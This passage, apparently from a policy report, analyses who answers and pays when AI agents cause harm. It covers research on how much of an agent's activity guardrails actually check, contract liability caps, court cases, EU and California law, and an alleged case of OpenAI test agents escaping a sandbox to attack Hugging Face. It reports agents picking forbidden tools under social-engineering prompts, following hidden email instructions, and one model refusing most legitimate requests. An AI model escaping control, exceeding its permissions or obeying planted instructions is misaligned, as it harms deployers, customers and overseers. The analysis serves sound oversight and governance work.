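Supporters of deployer responsibility can reply that the retailer doesn't need to understand the model to limit what it does. The retailer chose to let software issue refunds, gave it access to Stripe and left the returns record out of the check. Even when another company runs the whole agent, OpenAI's guide leaves the deployer to decide who may use it, which data and applications it may reach, how much authority it has and when a person must approve an action. The lab can't make those choices because it doesn't run the retailer's business. This reply is convincing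 for the $4,000 refund, because a rule requiring a logged return would have stopped the payment regardless of the model's reasoning.

The reply is weaker when an agent does harm with permissions that any sensible deployer would grant. A customer-service agent has to write to customers, and Who Gives A Crap's agent needed no other permission to confirm a false price. The reply is also weaker when the platform only reports actions after they happen, as Claude Cowork's event stream does. If the platform's other controls are too crude for a task, the deployer can only accept the risk or stop using the product for that task.

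It is still reasonable for the retailer to answer to its customers, who never chose the lab or the guardrail vendor. But it can do this properly only if its suppliers tell it what they know. CoSAI says labs should provide the results of simulated attacks, as well as model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and test results. Agent platforms should document how their agents behave and how people can override them. Chuvala recommends a contract that requires the lab to give notice of relevant changes to the model. A large bank may be able to negotiate that term, but a small retailer will probably have to accept the lab's standard contract.

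The CoSAI and Cloud Security Alliance frameworks are guidance and don't decide who pays. CoSAI explicitly leaves liability to regulation, contracts and organisations' own policies. The alliance's term "non-delegable" doesn't bind a court or prevent an Agent Owner from seeking money from a supplier. The retailer could be accountable for the $4,000 refund under both frameworks and still recover some of the money from its guardrail vendor. The lab could be accountable for the weakness in its model but, depending on the contract, owe the retailer nothing.

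## How much of an agent's activity do the controls check?

Under both frameworks, the retailer is responsible for a bad refund that its controls let through. That seems fair if the controls could have stopped it. The arguments for outside guardrails and for a lab's built-in controls depend just as much on whether the controls could have stopped it, which is a factual question.

A control can fail in three ways: the agent's action may never reach it, it may return the wrong verdict, or the verdict may be right but the outcome still bad because the action changed more than anyone approved. Evidence that a control avoids one of these failures doesn't show that it avoids the others. For example, the false-positive rate for Check Point's classifier covers only the text that a customer's software sends to it.

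### Which actions reach a control

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) worked out how many kinds of action each type of control can check. They began with 15 action paths, the routes by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a call to a remote tool server over the web. They then considered eight placements for a control, from no control at all to one in the operating system's kernel, the core program that other programs rely on to open files and network connections.

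For each pairing, a path counted as checked if an action on it would pass through the control. It counted as prevented if a separate barrier, such as a network block, would stop the action regardless of the policy. Some results depend on how a company connects its systems.

| Where the control sits | Paths checked, of 15 | Paths prevented | Paths that depend on the set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 |
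| Gateway for web-based tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| The same gateway, with direct network access blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct network access blocked | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| The harness's own permissions | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| The harness's own permissions plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Operating system's kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 |

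Adding a gateway to the harness's own permissions leaves the number of kinds of action checked at five. The gateway can still be worth buying, because it reads the request that the tool will receive and can apply rules that the harness lacks. Most of the systems that Toyoda and colleagues classified have narrow coverage. Gateways were the largest group, and only one control enforced rules in the kernel.

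These totals count all paths equally, so a gateway that checks one of 15 may check more or less than 7% of what an agent does. If the retailer's agent can only look up orders, issue refunds and send email, all through tool servers, and the retailer has closed every other route, a gateway that checks three paths could cover everything the agent does. A coding agent on a programmer's laptop takes many more kinds of action, so the same gateway would cover much less of its work.

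A control in the kernel has wide coverage, but it cannot observe which tool the agent called or what the request contained, although it can observe the file or network address that a program uses. It also picks up activity from unrelated programs and has to run on the same machine as the agent.

### What happened when the researchers ran the controls

Toyoda and colleagues then tried the placements on working systems. In each run, a harness replayed 15 fixed actions (the match with the number of paths is a coincidence) from a script, with no AI model involved, so every control faced the same actions. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what took place, and the researchers' software compared that record with the control's own log. The comparison was necessary because a control's log doesn't include actions the control never received.

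Before each run, the researchers' software also sent an action that the control had to refuse, which proved that the control was switched on. During the run, the software counted a refusal only if the sensor confirmed that the action hadn't happened.

One run combined the harness's permissions with Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit as a gateway. Together they checked seven of the 15 actions, and the other eight took effect without a policy check. ActPlane, the kernel-level control, also checked seven of the 15, allowing six and stopping one.

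ActPlane checked only seven of the 15 actions, although a kernel control could in principle check 13 of the 15 paths, because such a control checks only the events for which its developers have written a hook. None of these seven actions were among the seven that the harness and gateway had checked. Toyoda and colleagues didn't run all three controls together, but the separate results suggest that they would have checked 14 of the 15 actions. The researchers therefore recommend combining controls at different layers.

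The evidence is still thin. The 15 actions covered only four of the 15 paths, so the totals for the others come from analysis, not measurement. The researchers drew up the list of paths in discussion with two AI models, and another team might divide an agent's actions differently. ActPlane is a single, young product, and it failed to load on two other Linux kernel versions the researchers tried. However, a second harness produced the same counts with a simple gateway, and most of the placements the researchers repeated on a different type of processor gave matching results.

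Toyoda and colleagues also didn't test whether the controls made good decisions. A policy that allowed every refund would count as checking them all.

### Telling a model the rules, or taking the tools away

However accurate a control is, it can stop only the actions it checks. If harmful actions were spread evenly over those 15, a control that checked seven and correctly judged 95% of the harmful actions there would stop only about 44% of the total. A control can still be very reliable on the actions it does check, especially when the decision is simple.

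*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared two ways to restrict an agent's tools: telling the model which ones it may use, and removing the others from the list it is given. Uppala built a catalogue of 507 tools based on services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, and wrote 200 tasks meant to tempt an agent into using a tool outside its job. In one task, a person claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to issue an urgent $5,000 refund.

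Three models did all 200 tasks under three conditions. In the first, they had no guidance. In the second, their instructions listed the permitted tools and forbade all others. In the third, a proxy read the agent's role from a signed credential, returned only the tools for that role, and checked the role again when the agent called a tool. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

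| Model | No guidance | Told the rules | Behind the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, because a model can't choose a tool that isn't on its list. The result would be zero for any model as long as the proxy worked. The middle column is a real measurement, but it probably overstates the danger from current models, because all three models tested are small and none is close to the strongest models of late 2026.

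Uppala also required the models to pick a tool every time, so they couldn't decline. In a separate test, they could choose not to call one. On 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy, Haiku, when only told the rules, made no tool call 99% of the time, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. Haiku's result may partly reflect a general tendency not to act, since it completed only 19.3% of 140 legitimate requests under the same instructions.

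The proxy never refused a permitted call, but its effect on legitimate work varied by model. Compared with instructions alone, it raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% to 82.1% and lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%. On a single test machine, it added about 1.5 milliseconds to a typical request for the tool list, far less than a model takes to reply.

Uppala's guarantee holds only if the company that issues the credentials is trustworthy and keeps its signing key safe, nobody has tampered with the tool catalogue, and the agent can't pass work to another agent with wider permissions.

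Even when all of them hold, the test counts any use of a permitted tool as a success. The retailer's support agent needs the refund tool to do its job, so the proxy would offer it, and the $4,000 refund could go ahead. Uppala's result is good evidence for keeping refund tools away from an analytics agent, but it doesn't show which refunds a support agent should issue.

### Harder decisions about individual commands

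Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on the harder question of whether a command is safe given what the agent has already done. Tether caught more attacks overall than Claude Code's auto mode.

Separating the two benchmarks changes the comparison. On software-engineering tasks, auto mode with Tether's rules caught 143 of 145 attacks and stopped 1.7% of harmless runs. Tether caught all 145 but stopped 5.0% of harmless runs, so some companies would reasonably prefer auto mode's results. On system administration, auto mode with the same rules caught 164 of 199 attacks and stopped 14.7% of harmless runs, while Tether caught all 199 and stopped 2.3%. Auto mode could also give different verdicts on the same run, and Anthropic's own figures for auto mode vary from test to test.

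Some of Tether's false alarms are debatable. Of the 74 harmless runs it stopped, 50 involved unrequested edits to protected files, and seven involved connections to undeclared outside addresses. Sistla and colleagues think Tether was right to flag these 57 runs. Counting only the other 17 lowers the overall false-alarm rate from 4.7% to about 1%.

Even if a control stops only a small share of harmless runs, most of its alarms can be false, because attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, a control with Tether's overall results would stop that run and about 47 harmless ones.

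The perfect score also excludes runs that Tether couldn't fully trace. Sistla and colleagues examined the remaining runs that they could replay, and report that 28.2% of those on the system-administration benchmark and 22.1% on the software-engineering benchmark required a judgement about content that can't be made with fixed rules about files and network addresses, such as whether a permitted edit to a program was malicious.

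Tether could intercept a further 36.3% and 71.5% by banning whole kinds of operation that it doesn't yet analyse. One ban would cover all database use, which may be tolerable for some coding tasks but would stop a refund agent from looking up an order.

### Independent tests of commercial products

Buyers have much less independent evidence about the products on sale, and the best comparison covers text, not tool calls. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including Lakera Guard and general-purpose models instructed to act as guardrails. None of the three researchers sells guardrails. They measured detection, false alarms, speed and cost together because buyers weigh these differently. Some would prefer a control that catches 95% of attacks but costs a dollar and adds three seconds per call, while others would prefer one that catches 90% almost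 instantly for a tenth of a cent.

The best type of product depended on the task. The leading specialised products and the leading general models both caught 93–96% of harmful content, and the specialised products were typically about five times faster. General models were usually better at spotting jailbreaks, but the most advanced commercial ones cost ten to a hundred times as much. Two dedicated detectors did best on prompt injection.

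A retailer could use these results to choose a classifier for incoming letters, but should expect lower scores in practice, because Waibl and colleagues left borderline cases out of their harmful requests and real customers send many of them. They also excluded the classifiers that Anthropic runs around its own models, because other companies can't buy them separately. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a lab's built-in screening is better than an outside product.

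Vendors' own comparisons need more caution. Waibl and colleagues point out that one earlier index came from a guardrail vendor whose products topped most of the index's categories. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's comparison of its own product with Lakera Guard, similarly objects that Lakera's advertised false-positive rate of 0.1–0.2% comes from Lakera's internal benchmark.

Testing laboratories have started to design broader comparisons. NSS Labs has published a method for evaluating protection systems that work outside the model. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* sets out 32 scenarios for testing how products screen a model's inputs, its outputs and the text it retrieves from documents. Those categories don't include a separate test of tool calls, so a product could do well on them and still mishandle a tool call that issues a refund.

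### When an approved action leaves a bad result

A control can correctly approve an action that then has effects nobody approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that processes an invoice. The company approves a single change to its database, from "pending" to "paid". The database makes the change and reports success, but it also runs a trigger, a routine that starts automatically when a record changes, and this adds a notification that nobody approved. A control that examined the agent's request would find nothing wrong with it.

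Timing can also cause problems. The company might block the vendor after approving the payment but before the agent makes it. Or a payment service might accept a request and then lose contact before confirming it, so the agent tries again and pays twice.

Zhang and colleagues built a system called EffectMatch that compares the lasting changes a company approved, A, with the changes that the action produced, E. For the invoice, the two lists are:

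- A = {invoice 4711: pending → paid}
- E = {invoice 4711: pending → paid; new notification}

The result is "exact" if E is complete and equal to A, "diverged" if E is complete but different, and "indeterminate" if the system can't establish that E is complete. On a database, the process works like this:

1. The company's application records A before the agent acts. The approval applies only to the current state of the records and works only once.
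2. EffectMatch confirms that it can observe or block every route by which the command could make a lasting change. If it can't, it doesn't run the command.
3. It runs the command inside a transaction, which lets the database make changes provisionally.
4. It collects all the changes, including those made by triggers, and compares them with A.
5. If they match, it makes them permanent. If they don't, it cancels them all and saves the verdict, so that later tasks don't treat the invoice as paid.

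The researchers compared EffectMatch with a rule that inspected each database command before it ran. On three database tasks, the rule stopped all nine unapproved changes that were visible in the command. The researchers then kept the command unchanged but made the database add a record, lose one or alter a value. The rule let through all 27 of these executions, while EffectMatch stopped them all and completed the nine normal runs.

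On 12 tasks in shopping, customer support and travel, EffectMatch rejected all 117 incorrect results. A common safeguard, which cancels the work only when a tool reports an error, accepted all 117. It also blocked 12 correct results because a tool had reported an error that did no damage.

One experiment suggests that a smarter reviewer can't solve this problem by examining the request more carefully. It used 38 pairs of actions. The information available beforehand was identical within each pair, but one action had a hidden side effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol approved eight pairs and withheld approval from 30, so it allowed eight bad actions and held up 30 good ones. Any reviewer that gives the same answer to identical information must allow the bad action in a pair whenever it allows the good one. Checking the results correctly distinguished the two actions in all 38 pairs.

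The researchers introduced these faults deliberately, so the experiments don't measure how often real databases produce hidden changes. Someone also has to specify the right outcome in advance. Zhang and colleagues did this by hand for 15 tasks. For a larger test of 206 tasks, they used saved results from correct runs, which a business handling a new request wouldn't have.

The method is also weaker when another company holds the records. The retailer can cancel a provisional change in its own order database, but it can't hold Stripe's payment open while it checks the result. If Stripe's records were complete, EffectMatch could detect the mismatch after a double refund and stop any work that depended on the refund, but it couldn't get the money back.

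An action can match its approval exactly and still have a bad outcome. If a reviewer approved the $4,000 refund without looking at the returns record, the money would go out as approved. EffectMatch would catch an extra refund or a changed amount, but not the reviewer's mistake.

### What each view gains and loses

Supporters of independent controls can cite Uppala's result, because a limit outside the model holds even when the model ignores its instructions. Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent shouldn't write its own approval or report its own effects, since it would be vouching for itself. But neither point requires the controls to come from a separate company.

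The weak point of independent checks is coverage. A vendor that sells a gateway can check one to three of the 15 paths, plus a few more in some set-ups, while the harness's own permissions already check five. A vendor that installs software in the kernel could check far more, but it needs access to the machine, which a lab that runs the agent on its own servers can refuse.

The same facts strengthen the case for building safety into the platform. A lab that controls both the harness and the machine can combine detailed permissions with kernel checks. Better model training would solve less of the problem. It would make a model choose forbidden tools less often, but the model can't anticipate a hidden trigger in the retailer's database if nothing it has read mentions one.

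The evidence best supports dividing responsibility by layer. The harness and platform largely determine which actions reach a control. The retailer can specify what its records should look like after an action. The company that runs a tool is often the only one that can prevent or reverse an unexpected change inside that tool.

The evidence gives less support to the idea that the deployer should answer for everything. To repeat the guardscope measurement, a retailer would need a sensor in the operating system. It can't install one on a lab's servers, so it would be answering for gaps there that it can't measure. A retailer that runs its own agent has a much weaker excuse, because it can close the routes that its gateway doesn't check, require a logged return before any refund, and compare Stripe's payments with its own orders at the end of each day.

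## Who pays when a checked agent still does harm?

A retailer that closes those routes, requires a logged return and compares its records every day will still pay some bad refunds. The frameworks from CoSAI and the Cloud Security Alliance assign accountability for these refunds but don't specify who pays. The retailer's contracts with its suppliers determine which of them pays. When the agent harms someone who signed none of those contracts, such as by sending a customer's address to a stranger, who pays depends on courts and legislation.

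### What the suppliers promise

According to *Agentic AI* (2026), an analysis of technology contracts by the law firm Clifford Chance, the customer usually bears the risk of what an AI agent does. Suppliers typically provide their software "as is", without promising that it is accurate, reliable or fit for the customer's purpose. They may offer an indemnity, which is a promise to cover claims that outsiders bring against the customer, but usually only for intellectual property claims. Agents are more likely to harm outsiders in other ways, such as by misleading one of the customer's own customers or wrongly rejecting a job applicant.

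Most of these contracts also exclude certain kinds of loss, including lost profits, lost data and "consequential" losses (roughly, the knock-on effects of a failure). They cap liability for other losses at the fees the customer has paid. Clifford Chance adds that regulators and courts will expect the customer to explain what its agent did, although older contracts often give the customer no right to the logs it would need.

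Suppliers' published terms largely support the law firm's description, although the firm earns money when clients renegotiate their contracts. The table compares the terms of two guardrail vendors, an open-source guardrail and a lab. Large customers may have negotiated better terms.

| Supplier | Promise about the product | Most it will pay | Outsiders' claims it covers | Promise to stop every attack |
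|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Works substantially as documented | Fees for that product over the whole subscription | Intellectual property | None |
| Obsidian Security | Works materially as documented | 12 months' fees, or three times that if it breaks its data-protection duties | Intellectual property, and harm from breaking those duties | None |
| Microsoft, for its open-source toolkit | None | Nothing | None | None |
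| Anthropic | None: "as is" | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property | None |

If a product doesn't match its documentation, the warranty in CrowdStrike's *Terms and Conditions* entitles the customer only to a repair, a workaround or a refund for the unused part of the subscription. The customer also agrees not to hold CrowdStrike responsible for threats that its products fail to find. CrowdStrike provides features still in development without a warranty, so a retailer that relied on Falcon Guardian's pre-beta cloud coverage to check its refund agent might not be entitled even to a repair.

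Obsidian Security's *Terms Of Service* (2026) contain a similar warning that "no security product can detect or protect against all threats and misconfigurations". They are more generous in one respect, because neither the liability cap nor the exclusion of lost profits applies to gross negligence. A customer that proved extreme carelessness could therefore claim its full loss, though a single missed attack probably wouldn't be enough to prove it.

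These warranties are more useful when the product fails to do something specific that its documentation describes. If the documentation says the gateway holds every refund until a person approves it, and the gateway releases one without approval, the customer can point to the broken promise. It is harder to show a breach when a classifier misses a cleverly worded letter, unless the vendor has documented a detection rate.

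CrowdStrike also forbids customers to publish performance data about its products, though they may compare the products with others for their own use. Obsidian forbids customers to use its service for benchmarking. These clauses may help explain why buyers have so little independent evidence about commercial guardrails.

Microsoft released its Agent Governance Toolkit under the MIT licence, whose standard text provides software "as is" and excludes its authors' liability for any damages. These terms are reasonable for free software, but a retailer that chooses the toolkit has no supplier to claim from when a rule fails.

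Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for evaluating the model's outputs, including deciding where a person should review them. The terms define outputs as responses the service generates, so a proposed refund would probably count. Anthropic's liability limits cover negligence and product liability as far as the law allows and, unlike Obsidian's, make no exception for gross negligence. For beta features, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* reduce the cap to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less, and remove the indemnity.

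Some suppliers have written clauses specifically about agents. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, disclaims liability in its *Master Services Agreement* for the consequences of a customer's "acceptance of or failure to review" the agent's output. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* quotes several other clauses, though PromptArmor sells alerts about changes to such terms and so has a reason to make them sound alarming. Docker, a software-tools company, disclaims liability for an agent's actions even when they were foreseeable, and requires customers to defend it against outsiders' claims. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, appears to accept liability for defects in its AI features but leaves customers to review and approve what its agents do. The bank Chase holds whoever deploys an agent on its services responsible for the agent's errors, even when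 the agent exceeds its authority.

Security companies can offer more than this. CrowdStrike's *Falcon Complete Warranty* (2021) covered certain expenses after a security incident, up to a cap, for customers of a service that CrowdStrike's staff help run. A vendor can more easily make such a promise when it controls how the customer uses the product. A bad refund with no intruder might not count as a security incident, so the retailer would need a warranty written for agents' mistakes. Clifford Chance expects suppliers to offer better terms as agents spread, just as they did when businesses moved to online software.

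### A $400,000 loss

Suppose a mistake in the returns check lets the retailer's agent pay 1,000 bad refunds of $400 each. Every refund is below the $500 limit, so none goes to a person, and the retailer loses $400,000 before anyone notices. The guardrail vendor's contract caps its liability at a year's fees of $60,000. The lab's contract does the same, at $30,000. If both companies pay the maximum, the calculation is:

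$400,000 − $60,000 − $30,000 = $310,000

The retailer bears $310,000, or 77.5% of the loss. Small differences in the contracts change the result a good deal:

| Situation | Guardrail vendor pays | Lab pays | Retailer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pay up to their caps | $60,000 | $30,000 | $310,000 |
| The guardrail's cap covers a three-year subscription | $180,000 | $30,000 | $190,000 |
| The lab's feature was in beta, with a $1,000 cap | $60,000 | $1,000 | $339,000 |
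| The guardrail was free under the MIT licence | $0 | $30,000 | $370,000 |
| Both contracts exclude this kind of loss | $0 | $0 | $400,000 |

The second row follows CrowdStrike's formula, which counts fees for the whole subscription. Anthropic's formula counts only fees the customer has paid in the previous 12 months. A retailer that had paid $2,500 a month for two months would have a cap of $5,000, even if it planned to stay for years.

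The first four rows are also optimistic, because a cap limits what a supplier might owe without guaranteeing any payment. The retailer would first have to show that the supplier broke the contract or was otherwise legally at fault. If its only remedy under the guardrail vendor's warranty is a repair or a partial refund of fees, it may recover far less than the $60,000.

The two sides could also dispute whether the refunds are a direct loss. The retailer would say they are, since the money left its account. The supplier could answer that its software only failed to flag some requests, and that the payments were a consequence of decisions by the agent and the retailer. If the supplier won that argument, the exclusion would apply and the retailer would bear the whole loss.

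The retailer may recover some of the money from the customers who received it. Honest customers may return a mistaken refund when asked, but fraudsters will be hard to find. Any legal costs would reduce what it recovers.

Negotiating higher caps would have limited effect. To cover the whole loss, the two caps would have to add up to more than four times their present total, and a vendor that charges $60,000 a year has little reason to accept that risk at the same price. Clifford Chance thinks customers may win higher caps in large or custom deals but perhaps not for off-the-shelf tools. It advises companies with weak contracts to limit what the agent can do. In this case, the retailer could have kept the loss to about $20,000 by limiting total refunds to $20,000 a day, checking the returns records every evening and stopping the agent on the first day.

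### Customers and job applicants

A liability cap in the retailer's contract with a supplier doesn't normally bind a customer who never signed it. The best-known case about such a customer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024 by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow that, so Air Canada refused to pay him the difference.

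Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). It found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply and considered the matter closed.

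The decision doesn't bind other courts. It concerned a chatbot's words rather than an agent's actions, and the tribunal didn't have to divide the loss between the airline and its technology suppliers. But the reasoning would fit the refund agent. If the agent promised a customer in writing a refund that the retailer's policy forbids, a guardrail that checks only payments could block the refund, but the customer could still sue the retailer over the promise.

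Mobley v. Workday tests whether an outsider can sue the supplier instead. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and all of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. He argues that the software discriminates by race, age and disability.

US employment law defines an employer to include "any agent" of the employer, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let part of Mobley's case against Workday continue because Mobley alleged that employers had delegated part of their hiring to the company. She described its software as taking part in decisions, not "simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth". She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those about disparate impact,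 in which a practice that looks neutral does more harm to a protected group.

In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for the age claim to go ahead on behalf of applicants nationwide. Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications during the period at issue, so Chang thinks, in *Algorithm as Agent*, that the group could be the largest of its kind.

Workday has kept fighting the age claim. HR Dive reports that in January 2026 it argued that the age-discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts have held. In March it asked for permission to appeal that point before the case was finished. In June the court let disability claims proceed. FMG Law, a law firm, says these rest partly on allegations that the software uses signs such as gaps in employment, which could be linked to illness. Another firm,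 Duane Morris, stresses that the June decision wasn't a final ruling on the merits. The rulings so far allow Mobley to try to prove his case, without deciding whether Workday discriminated.

Chang proposes that a vendor can be liable as the employer's agent if its software substantially influences the decision, but not if it only supplies a tool, such as a database with no scoring. But the law normally requires an agent to be under its principal's control, and an employer can't inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang answers that employers keep enough control because they can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a decision or end the contract.

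By that reasoning, a policy engine that applies the retailer's own $500 limit looks like a tool, while a classifier whose vendor chose what counts as suspicious is closer to taking part in the decision. If a company used such a classifier with a hiring agent, and the classifier blocked more applications from people writing in a second language, those applicants might try Mobley's argument against the guardrail vendor. That argument depends on the wording of employment law, so a customer who was wrongly refused a refund would need a different legal basis for suing the vendor.

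### The defence that the AI acted on its own

California has gone further than the tribunal in Moffatt by rejecting Air Canada's kind of argument by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a company sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system it developed, modified or used can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law stops defendants from blaming the agent's independence, but it doesn't make anyone automatically liable. The person suing still has to prove the rest of the case. A defendant can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. If the retailer's agent sent customers' addresses to a stranger, for example, the retailer could present evidence that the lab had hidden a known weakness or that the guardrail vendor had shipped a faulty update.

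The wording covers labs and deployers fairly clearly, since they develop and use AI. A guardrail vendor that trains a classifier also develops AI, but someone would have to show that the classifier helped cause the harm. A simple rule engine may fall outside the law, because the law defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to produce an output. It is uncertain how courts will apply that definition to guardrails.

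### When a guardrail is a defective product

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless someone substantially modifies them. The new directive's main advantage for an injured person is that they don't have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage.

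Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used only for work, data used for professional purposes, and purely financial losses. The retailer therefore can't use it to recover the $400,000, and a customer who never received a refund can't use it to recover that refund.

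Under the directive, software, including AI, counts as a product whether it runs on the buyer's computer or in the cloud. A guardrail sold on its own therefore appears to be a product. When it is built into an agent or connected to one, it also appears to be a component, because the directive defines components to include intangible items. The directive doesn't mention guardrails, so this is an interpretation, and no court has yet had the chance to confirm it.

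Suppose a company sells an agent that tidies people's home computers, with another vendor's guardrail built in. The guardrail misses malicious instructions hidden in an email, and the agent follows them and deletes a customer's family photographs. The customer can claim against the agent's manufacturer. The customer can also claim against the guardrail vendor if the guardrail was defective, that defect made the agent defective, and the agent's manufacturer built the guardrail in or agreed to its being connected. If both are liable, the customer can recover the full amount from either.

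The hardest question would be whether a guardrail that misses one attack is defective. It is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Blycha and colleagues note that a court must also consider the product's reasonably foreseeable uses and its ability to keep learning after release. The vendor could argue that nobody can expect a classifier to catch everything. The customer could answer that the guardrail was included to stop hidden instructions. If the guardrail had correctly applied a rule that allowed deletions, the customer would have a much weaker claim against the guardrail's vendor and a stronger one against the company that wrote the rule.

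Under the directive, companies can't use contracts to limit what they owe an injured person, but they can agree how to divide the compensation between themselves. A manufacturer that uses a small software company's component can agree not to seek repayment from that company. A startup could therefore sell a guardrail to a large agent maker and leave the larger company with the final cost, although the injured person could still sue the startup directly.

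Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, and the volunteers who wrote it aren't. Microsoft's toolkit is a harder case because Microsoft gives the toolkit away but also sells a platform for building agents. A court might have to decide whether the free toolkit is part of that business.

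A retailer that builds an agent for its own use can count as a manufacturer too. This will rarely matter for refunds, because the harm is usually financial. It could matter more if the agent changed the settings on a customer's heating system and damaged the house.

### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties before anything goes wrong and allows regulators to fine companies, but it doesn't give victims a right to compensation. Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. The retailer that builds its own refund agent can be both, while the lab is the provider of the general-purpose model the agent runs on.

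According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), most agents count as AI systems but aren't automatically "high-risk", and most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. That category covers certain safety components and eight areas of use, including education and the administration of justice. Employment is another of those areas, so software like Workday's could qualify, though a refund agent probably wouldn't.

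When Microsoft released its toolkit in April 2026, it gave August 2026 as the date for the EU's duties on high-risk AI systems. The EU has since delayed them. Gardhouse and colleagues give the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas of use and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

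The Act has no separate role for guardrail vendors, but it covers companies that supply tools or components for a high-risk system. These suppliers must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical help the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A company building a hiring agent could use this rule to ask a commercial guardrail vendor for details that its standard contract leaves out. The rule wouldn't help with Microsoft's toolkit, which is open source, although the company could read the code.

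Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act suits agents. Its rules are designed for companies with clear roles and systems whose risks stay fairly stable after release. They argue that agents widen the gaps between what labs, builders and deployers know, and that requiring providers to disclose more doesn't solve the problem of responsibility being spread across many companies.

### California's suit against OpenAI

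On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI had removed safeguards from the models for testing, ignored or missed signs over the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

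No court has ruled on these allegations. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation, and that CyberScoop, the news site that published the story, had asked the company for comment.

The suit shows that a state can pursue a lab without waiting for a victim or a deployer to sue. California relies on its law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms the community. It is seeking court orders and civil penalties. The penalties would go to the government, so they wouldn't repay a company whose systems the agents had damaged.

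However, the case concerns OpenAI's internal testing. OpenAI trained the models, ran the test environment and put the agents to work, so it held most of the roles normally split between a retailer, a lab and a guardrail vendor. A ruling against it would therefore reveal little about how a court would divide the loss from a refund agent. It could reveal more about how courts treat a company that fails to act on warnings from its own monitoring system.

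### Does a guardrail prove reasonable care?

In a negligence case, a court usually has to decide whether the defendant took reasonable precautions against a foreseeable harm. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that the law doesn't hold companies absolutely responsible for every act of a human agent or every failure of a machine. Responsibility depends on what they could foresee and what precautions they took. A guardrail could therefore help a deployer's defence. How much it would help is largely a prediction, but courts have ruled on comparable precautions.

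Legal scholars disagree about how much a deployer can foresee. Reed and colleagues cite Andrew Selbst's argument that many AI errors may be unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system reached its decision. Blycha and colleagues reply, in effect, that a company has to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. They argue that published accidents have already put deployers on notice that agents can take unauthorised, irreversible actions. They also promote their own system for controlling agents, so they benefit if precautions become compulsory. Their argument is still stronger for a customer-service agent. A retailer may be unable to predict which sentence will mislead its agent, but it can easily predict that the agent might send a customer's details to the wrong person.

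American courts sometimes weigh a precaution with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

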